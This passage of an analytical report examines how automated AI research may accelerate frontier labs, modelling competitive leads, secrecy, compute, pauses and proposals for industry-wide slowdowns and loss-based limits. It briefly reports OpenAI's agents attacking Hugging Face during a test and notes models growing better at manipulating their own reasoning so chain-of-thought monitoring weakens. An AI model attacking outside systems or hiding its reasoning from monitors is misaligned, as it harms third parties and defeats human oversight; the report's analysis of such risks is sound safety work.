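Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first explanation would weaken the claim that Anthropic has nearly doubled its pace, while the second would make the comparison with other developers unfair to Anthropic. Across METR's other choices of data and method, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so one can't rule out, from the index alone, that the acceleration was small.

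Benchmarks have also become worse at distinguishing between the best models. Once a model answers nearly every question on a test correctly, better models can hardly score higher. This saturation normally hides progress, but it also leaves the index dependent on a few new tests that remain hard, so the index can jump if a laboratory happens to train on similar tasks. OpenAI's loss figures avoid saturation because no model is close to predicting every token.

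Revenue, which does not depend on benchmarks, has also grown faster each year. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, combined growth would have risen towards 10-fold a year even if neither company's growth sped up.

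### Tests and real work

The AECI consists of tasks that a program or an examiner can mark as right or wrong. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such tests select for tidy problems and exaggerate what AI can do in a real job. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. The length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than in the *AI 2027* scenario or an extrapolation of METR's measurements. He uses little data from Anthropic because it has published less detail than OpenAI.

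Naam's objection applies mainly to forecasts. A model can be much worse at real work than at tests and still be improving twice as fast as before at both. But he also finds that the gap between the two is widening, and if so, a doubled pace on benchmarks would overstate the gain in useful ability. METR accepts that its result covers only well-specified tasks and that the AECI may exaggerate progress, but it also cites evidence that the index has sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects.

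The gap may matter less for pre-training research than for most office work, because the loss of a small training run is a well-specified target. It still matters for deciding which questions to ask and whether the evidence answers them, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did badly.

### Forecasts

Pachocki thinks AI could produce a wave of fundamental advances in pre-training "as soon as 2027". He bases this on mathematics, where OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year and began getting important results one after another once it used a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. He argues that deep learning could change just as suddenly, because researchers in the field have often missed simple ideas for years.

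Pachocki partly concedes a weakness in this comparison when he notes that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does. A mathematician can check a proof without training a model, but a new optimizer has to pass tests at several model sizes. So even if agents produced many good ideas in a week, those ideas might take many months to reach released models.

OpenAI still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and says it is making strong progress. A company's target is weaker evidence than a forecast from someone with nothing to gain. OpenAI met its target for an automated research intern on time, though only by its own measurements.

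Outside forecasters have moved their predicted dates earlier since METR's publication. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation index and concluded that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, and that near-full automation was plausible by the end of that year. These dates depend heavily on the curve fitted to the index, which rose from 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. A straight line through those points reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% in February 2028, while an S-shaped curve reaches 50% in October 2026 and 95% in March 2027. Two measurements are too few to show which curve is right, and a model's ratings of its own work are weak evidence for either.

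The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* described an intelligence explosion in that year, also revised its estimates. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had come to expect a later date but now says the explosion will probably happen in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, calls this one of the two most prominent reactions to METR's findings. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

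Several of these forecasts respond to the same assessment of one company, so they are not independent. A doubled pace of progress would also not be enough for them to come true, because a laboratory could keep up that pace for years without an intelligence explosion. For Kokotajlo's date to be right, each generation of models must speed up research by more than the last. METR found a significant risk of this but did not show that it had begun.

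## Why laboratories treat automated research as a competitive advantage

OpenAI directs its research towards AI that can improve itself because its leaders expect to fall behind otherwise. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, calls this "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research moving forward". He adds that he doesn't think researchers collectively should greatly accelerate deep learning research, especially in the short term. Each laboratory may gain by moving faster than its rivals, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slow down.

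A laboratory can gain a lead long before it fully automates its research. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR criticized the company for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

### How a faster pace becomes a lead

Suppose two laboratories start level. One begins to progress at twice the old pace, and its rival continues at the old pace. If nothing leaks, the gap grows by one month of old-pace progress each month, so it reaches 12 months after a year. In practice the rival reads papers, hires people and studies the leader's products. If half of any lead leaks away every h months, the gap changes each month by this amount:

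(leader's pace − rival's pace) − (ln 2 / h) × gap

The gap stops growing when the leak cancels the difference in pace:

settled gap = (leader's pace − rival's pace) × h / ln 2

With a difference of 1 and a half-life of four months, the gap settles at 4/0.693, or about 5.8 months. It reaches half of this after four months, and after a year it is 5.0 months.

| Leader's pace (rival at 1) | Half of the lead leaks in 2 months | 4 months | 8 months | 12 months |
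|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 11.5 | 23.1 | 34.6 |

The three paces are METR's central estimate for Anthropic and the two ends of its range. The table assumes that the rival has not sped up. This is unrealistic for OpenAI, whose losses also fell faster in 2026. If the rival moved at 1.6 times the old pace and the leader at twice the old pace, a half-life of four months would give a gap of only 2.3 months.

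These gaps are measured in months of progress at the old pace, and the calendar gap is shorter. Once the gap has settled, the rival also moves at twice the old pace, because each calendar month it makes one month of progress through its own work and gets another from the leader. It therefore reaches the leader's present level in 5.8/2, or 2.9, calendar months. If the leader triples its pace, the calendar gap rises to 3.8 months, and with a half-life of four months it stays below 5.8 months however fast the leader goes. A short calendar gap could still matter a great deal, because a very fast leader would achieve much more in those months.

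The model also leaves out feedback. A leader can use its better AI models to do research, so its advantage in pace may grow with its lead. In the year to October 2026, Anthropic made about as much progress as it would have made in 24 months at its old pace, and METR's central figures imply that AI now adds about 0.72 to its pace. If AI added nothing at the start of that year, each month's worth of progress at the old pace increased the pace by about 0.03. With feedback of that strength on both sides, the gap would settle at 7.0 months instead of 5.8. It would grow without limit only if each month of lead added more than 0.17 to the pace. This very rough calculation suggests that leakage can limit a lead even when AI is already speeding up research.

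### Secrecy and unreleased models

Doubling the half-life of a lead widens the gap as much as doubling the advantage in pace, so a laboratory has a strong reason to hide its methods. In the statement that ETV Bharat published, Sam McCandlish gave two reasons for Anthropic's redactions to METR's report. He wrote that an account of what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive, and that "it risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He argued that a faster race would increase the risks METR was worried about. He also accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Both reasons favour secrecy, so outsiders can't tell which was decisive.

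OpenAI was more open about its base models. Pachocki conceded that publishing the company's losses "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged the industry's need for shared safety measures more important. The two companies were deciding about different kinds of information. A rival that learns OpenAI has reached a log-perplexity of 0.76 knows that this level is possible and how far behind it is, but still has to find out how to reach it. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that OpenAI's decision shows such figures can't be very commercially sensitive. He is probably right about losses, but his argument doesn't extend to the methods used to achieve them.

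A laboratory can also keep its best model for its own staff. The Indian Express reports that the first of Anthropic's three newest internal models finished training in July, and it was still unreleased when METR published its findings in November. Anthropic's researchers may therefore have been able to use it for more than three months before any outsider could, which is about as long as the calendar gap in the example above. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that AI companies also run their own models with far more compute than the public does.

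If rivals can't use a model, they can't train their own models on its output, a practice called distillation. According to Pachocki, preventing distillation was a secondary reason OpenAI hid the written reasoning of o1-preview, its first released reasoning model. His main reason was to keep the reasoning free of training pressure so that people could monitor it.

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public even though research itself is unlikely to slow. Withholding them could reduce misuse, but it would also protect the leading laboratory's position by giving rivals less to study.

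A laboratory that holds a model back loses sales. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $47 billion in May, and Todd points out that more revenue also means more money for compute. A laboratory that kept its best models private for too long might lose the income that pays for its research.

### How a lead leaks away

People carry knowledge between companies when they change jobs. According to Axios, competition for the few researchers who can advance the frontier is just as important as funding and computing power. Karpathy's move to Anthropic's pre-training team is a prominent example, although he had left OpenAI years earlier and is more likely to have brought skill than recent secrets.

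Recruitment can spread information to competing laboratories even when the candidate brings none to the new employer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, other companies become much more interested in those practices. Laboratories presumably learn about each other's research priorities in similar ways.

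Published methods spread fastest. Muon, proposed publicly in 2024, has spread to large models in China and at Microsoft. Research agents may speed up this borrowing, since Karpathy's and Prime Intellect's agents both made gains by adopting methods that people had published. If agents cut the half-life of a laboratory's lead from four months to two, they would cancel the benefit of doubling the leader's advantage in research speed.

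A laboratory that sells its models also supplies rivals with tools for their own research, since a competitor can buy a good coding agent instead of building one. If the laboratory withholds its newest model, the competitor has to use an older one, but the older model may still speed up its research considerably.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so such models limit how far behind a competitor's tools can be. Suppose the best open models are about as good as the frontier was four months ago. In the mathematical model, a leader working at twice the old pace has a calendar lead of four months if the half-life is about 5.5 months. But the weights don't reveal the training data, the failed experiments or the training software, so a company can have such an open model without being able to build its successor.

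Catching up also takes less compute than leading. MIRI estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year, which works out to 2.5- to 3.9-fold in four months. At that rate, a rival four months behind would need 26 to 40% of the leader's original training compute.

Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, thinks other companies will find it hard to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, he cites their revenue and benchmark scores, and recent results in mathematics. But Microsoft's latest base model is evidence that another company can stay fairly close in pre-training. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, reported that MAI-2 Base has a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's evaluation data, which he described as roughly similar to that of the base model of GPT-5.6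 Sol.

OpenAI has since reached a loss of 0.76 or below. With the exponent from the refitted Chinchilla formula, moving from 0.819 to 0.76 takes about 1.5 times as much effective compute if the lowest possible loss is zero, 3 times if it is 0.5 and 11 times if it is 0.65. The lowest possible loss is unknown, so Microsoft could be quite close or far behind. Microsoft also has an unusual relationship with OpenAI, including access to its evaluation data, so other companies may find it harder to keep up.

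### Whether automation adds to the advantage of compute

Agents run on chips, so a laboratory with less hardware can run fewer agents as well as fewer experiments. Good agents could help it choose experiments more carefully and waste fewer of them, but the shortage still lowers both factors in Greenblatt's formula for the speed of research, labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

If people do all the labour and two laboratories have equally good staff, the one with twice the compute does research 2^0.45, or 1.37, times as fast. If agents do all the labour and their number is proportional to the compute, doubling the compute also doubles the labour, so research becomes twice as fast. The middle column of the table assumes that agents account for half of labour's exponent.

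| Compute advantage | Speed advantage if people do all the labour | If people and agents share it | If agents do all the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 4 times | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 10 times | 2.8 | 5.3 | 10 |

A laboratory with half its rival's compute could once have kept up by having about 1.8 times as much human labour. If agents did all the work, its agents would need to get 3.5 times as much done per chip. Automation therefore makes a hardware shortage harder to overcome, at least if labour and compute replace each other as easily as Greenblatt assumes. Today's laboratories are probably somewhere between the first two columns, because people still set priorities and correct the agents.

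Pachocki similarly calls automated AI research "a more dramatic form of scaling intelligence with compute", and he thinks meaningful progress in algorithms tends to go with access to compute. Around 2017, OpenAI reached the same conclusion about ordinary research when it decided it needed far more compute than it had planned. It has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, so it has an interest in this view being right, but the arithmetic does not depend on that interest.

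This is consistent with METR's finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, because training is only one use of a laboratory's chips. Anthropic could have increased its compute for agents and experiments much faster than its compute for training.

Research agents use the same chips that Anthropic needs to serve customers, so any compute it gives them can't earn revenue, at least until the research pays off. A PitchBook analyst told Morningstar, in *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, that Anthropic can't sell its models' output if it lacks the computing capacity. It would have to limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer compute elsewhere. The analyst wanted to know how much of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028 was already under contract and how much was being built.

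Better agents could still let a smaller laboratory overtake a larger one. In the table, both are assumed to have equally useful agents, data and records of past experiments. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that good records can matter more than the choice of model.

### Where the money and people are going

OpenAI has put automated research ahead of other work its models could do. Pachocki believes the company could make its models better at mathematical research if it focused on doing so, but it has not prioritized this because it considers self-improvement and automated alignment research more urgent. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend.) Building an automated AI researcher is part of the first of OpenAI's three stated priorities.

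OpenAI's internal usage gives some idea of the cost. At customer prices, its median researcher uses over $600 of its models a day, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. The same calculation gives more than $1.75 million for each researcher in the top tenth. OpenAI's actual costs are lower because it doesn't pay customer prices for its own models, but when capacity is short, internal use means giving up some sales.

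Investors are supplying far larger sums for general AI development. xAI raised $20 billion in one funding round to expand its infrastructure and develop AI, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. ETV Bharat reported in early November that Anthropic's planned sale of shares could be the largest ever. These sums pay for chips, staff and products as well as research agents, so they are weak evidence of how much companies invest in automated research.

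Companies that raise money also have a reason to make their progress sound dramatic. Scientific American reported that Mark Riedl, a professor of computing at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote that the big AI companies were joining a "hype train" about self-improvement. His criticism applies most strongly to forecasts and staff surveys. OpenAI's loss figures are harder to dismiss as hype, although the company chose the test data and when to publish.

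### The cost of slowing down alone

Automated research increases what a laboratory loses if it slows down and its rivals do not. A company that pauses its agents loses the work they would have done and the models that would have made the next agents better. Quartz reports that in a January 2026 essay, Amodei used the word "trap" for the trillions of dollars at stake in AI, which make restraint difficult.

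The following month, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires for more capable models, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warns in the policy that some future safety measures may be difficult or impossible without action across the industry.

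In the model of a lead, the length of pause that such a condition allows depends on the rival's pace. A laboratory with a settled lead of 5.8 months could stop completely for four months before a rival at the old pace caught up. If the rival moved at 1.6 times the old pace, the lead would be 2.3 months, and a complete stop would erase it in less than six weeks. As more companies automate their research, a policy that lets only the leader pause may allow very short pauses or none at all.

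In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during a test. The company then strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its research systems. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company also estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as the model activity it monitored.

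A short pause does less lasting damage to a lead than a permanent slowdown. If the leader in the earlier example stopped all work for two weeks, its lead would fall from 5.8 to 4.8 months, and it would regain half of the loss within four months. Monitoring that permanently added 20% to the compute used by agents would reduce research effort by about 10%, if agents did all the labour. If the leader's overall pace fell by the same proportion, its lead would settle at about 4.7 months for as long as the monitoring continued. Commercial pressure may therefore discourage routine safeguards more than it discourages pauses, though pauses get more attention.

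### Proposals to slow down together

Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, called for a way for leading developers and governments to slow or pause frontier development together. In July, employees of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which argued, according to The AI Daily Brief, that competitive pressure prevents any one company or country from slowing alone. The signatories asked only for US government support for an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need.

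Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made a more detailed proposal in September. He did not ask companies to stop training models. He wanted them to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access similar to an employee's. They check its safety practices, including those used during training.
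2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some kinds of agreement would need government help because they are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones and to verify that they comply.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of more capable ones. He argues that even one or two extra years would now be very useful. If all the leading companies slowed down, they could use the time without giving up their commercial advantage.

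In the model, an equal slowdown keeps the competitors in the same order but can change the size of their leads. If the leader slowed from twice the old pace to 1.5 times while its rival stayed at the old pace, the settled gap would fall by half. If both slowed by 25%, the gap would fall by only a quarter. A leader would therefore prefer an agreement that slowed everyone in proportion, while a follower would prefer a speed limit that affected only companies faster than itself.

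Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk also expressed support. But Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also disagreed with the proposal, according to The Indian Express.

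Part of China's objection is that Amodei wants the United States to keep its lead while it slows down. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restrictions on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation. These measures would make an American lead last longer, so American companies would lose less by slowing down, but China would have less reason to join them.

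Pachocki gives a different reason to keep training much smarter models quickly, which is that defenders need capable AI to protect computer systems and guard against dangerous AI. He calls this the strongest argument he sees for speed, but says it must not become an excuse for recklessness.

In November, Amodei proposed that American law include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, along with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and control of the pace of frontier development. He still considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. He also acknowledges a tension in Anthropic's strategy, since leading gives the company more influence over others' safety practices but also speeds up the whole field.

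Anthropic was more cautious in the prospectus for its share sale. According to Mowshowitz, it states that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Investors therefore can't read the essay as a commitment to develop or release models more slowly. The wording doesn't prove that Anthropic intends to race, since a company has to avoid misleading investors.

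### A common limit based on loss

Agreements to slow down need a way to measure progress. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Unlike a limit on training compute, a limit on perplexity would also cover gains from better algorithms. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, speaking in a personal capacity, prefers perplexity to compute for this reason, although he doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure.

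Pachocki's example of a safety milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. In September he explained why this method was becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, and they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Better pre-training also lets them do more without writing any reasoning, so a lower loss may make a model more capable while leaving less reasoning to monitor.

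OpenAI's chief scientist didn't propose a number for the first limit. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters noted that he also didn't specify what the milestone would be, how developers would measure it or who would verify it. Altman endorsed the idea of common limits, and Suleyman responded with Microsoft's figure of 0.819.

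Suleyman's figure is directly comparable with OpenAI's because Microsoft used the same test data and tokenizer, which most companies can't do. Suppose two models with different tokenizers are tested on the same text. One has a loss of 0.80 per token and averages four bytes per token, and the other has a loss of 0.90 and averages five. Their losses in bits per byte are 0.80/(4 × ln 2), or 0.29, and 0.90/(5 × ln 2), or 0.26, so the second model predicts the text better despite its higher loss per token. Suleyman suggests that companies may need to report bits per byte for this reason, and that they will need different test data.

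Mowshowitz also notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could affect comparisons within its own series. There is little held-out data, and the researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

A more serious problem is that pre-training loss doesn't measure improvements from later training. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing that pre-training improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, even though the models became far more capable. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress, including reasoning models. Limits would also have to cover the later stages, and nobody has yet proposed a measure for those as simple as loss.

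Developers could also stay within a limit by choosing training data that left their model poor at predicting the official test text but very good at other tasks. Keeping the test data secret and using several kinds of text would make this harder, but evaluators would still have to judge whether a developer had deliberately caused a surprisingly high loss.

### Verification and the incentive to cheat

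Evaluators could check a model's loss without learning how the company had achieved it. They would have to run the finished base model on text the company had not seen. This makes a loss limit easier to verify than a rule about research methods. But the evaluators would also have to know about every large training run, since a company could submit one model for testing and keep a better one for its own research.

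Companies are reluctant to give outsiders the same access as employees. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that the promise of such access has not been fully kept in practice, partly because laboratories have intellectual property to hide. He also worries that companies could satisfy the letter of a safety law while ignoring its purpose. His example is that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for a California law alongside its own safety policy.

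Competition law may limit agreements between companies, and securities law can limit what one company publishes. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to release its losses, but noted that it was in a quiet period until 14 December after selling its shares. Publishing new figures could also expose Anthropic to claims that it should have included them in the prospectus. Microsoft is also a public company and did publish, so the restriction may apply mainly to companies that have just gone public.

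An agreement would be most useful if evaluators could detect cheating early. Suppose two laboratories agree to return to the old pace, but one secretly continues at twice that pace. If a lead has a half-life of four months, the cheater would be 0.9 months ahead after one month, 2.3 after three and 5.0 after a year. If evaluators working inside the company discovered the breach within a month, the cheater would gain little. If outsiders had to wait for a product release to discover it, the cheater could gain most of the possible lead, and its rivals would have reason to start cheating before they had proof of the breach.
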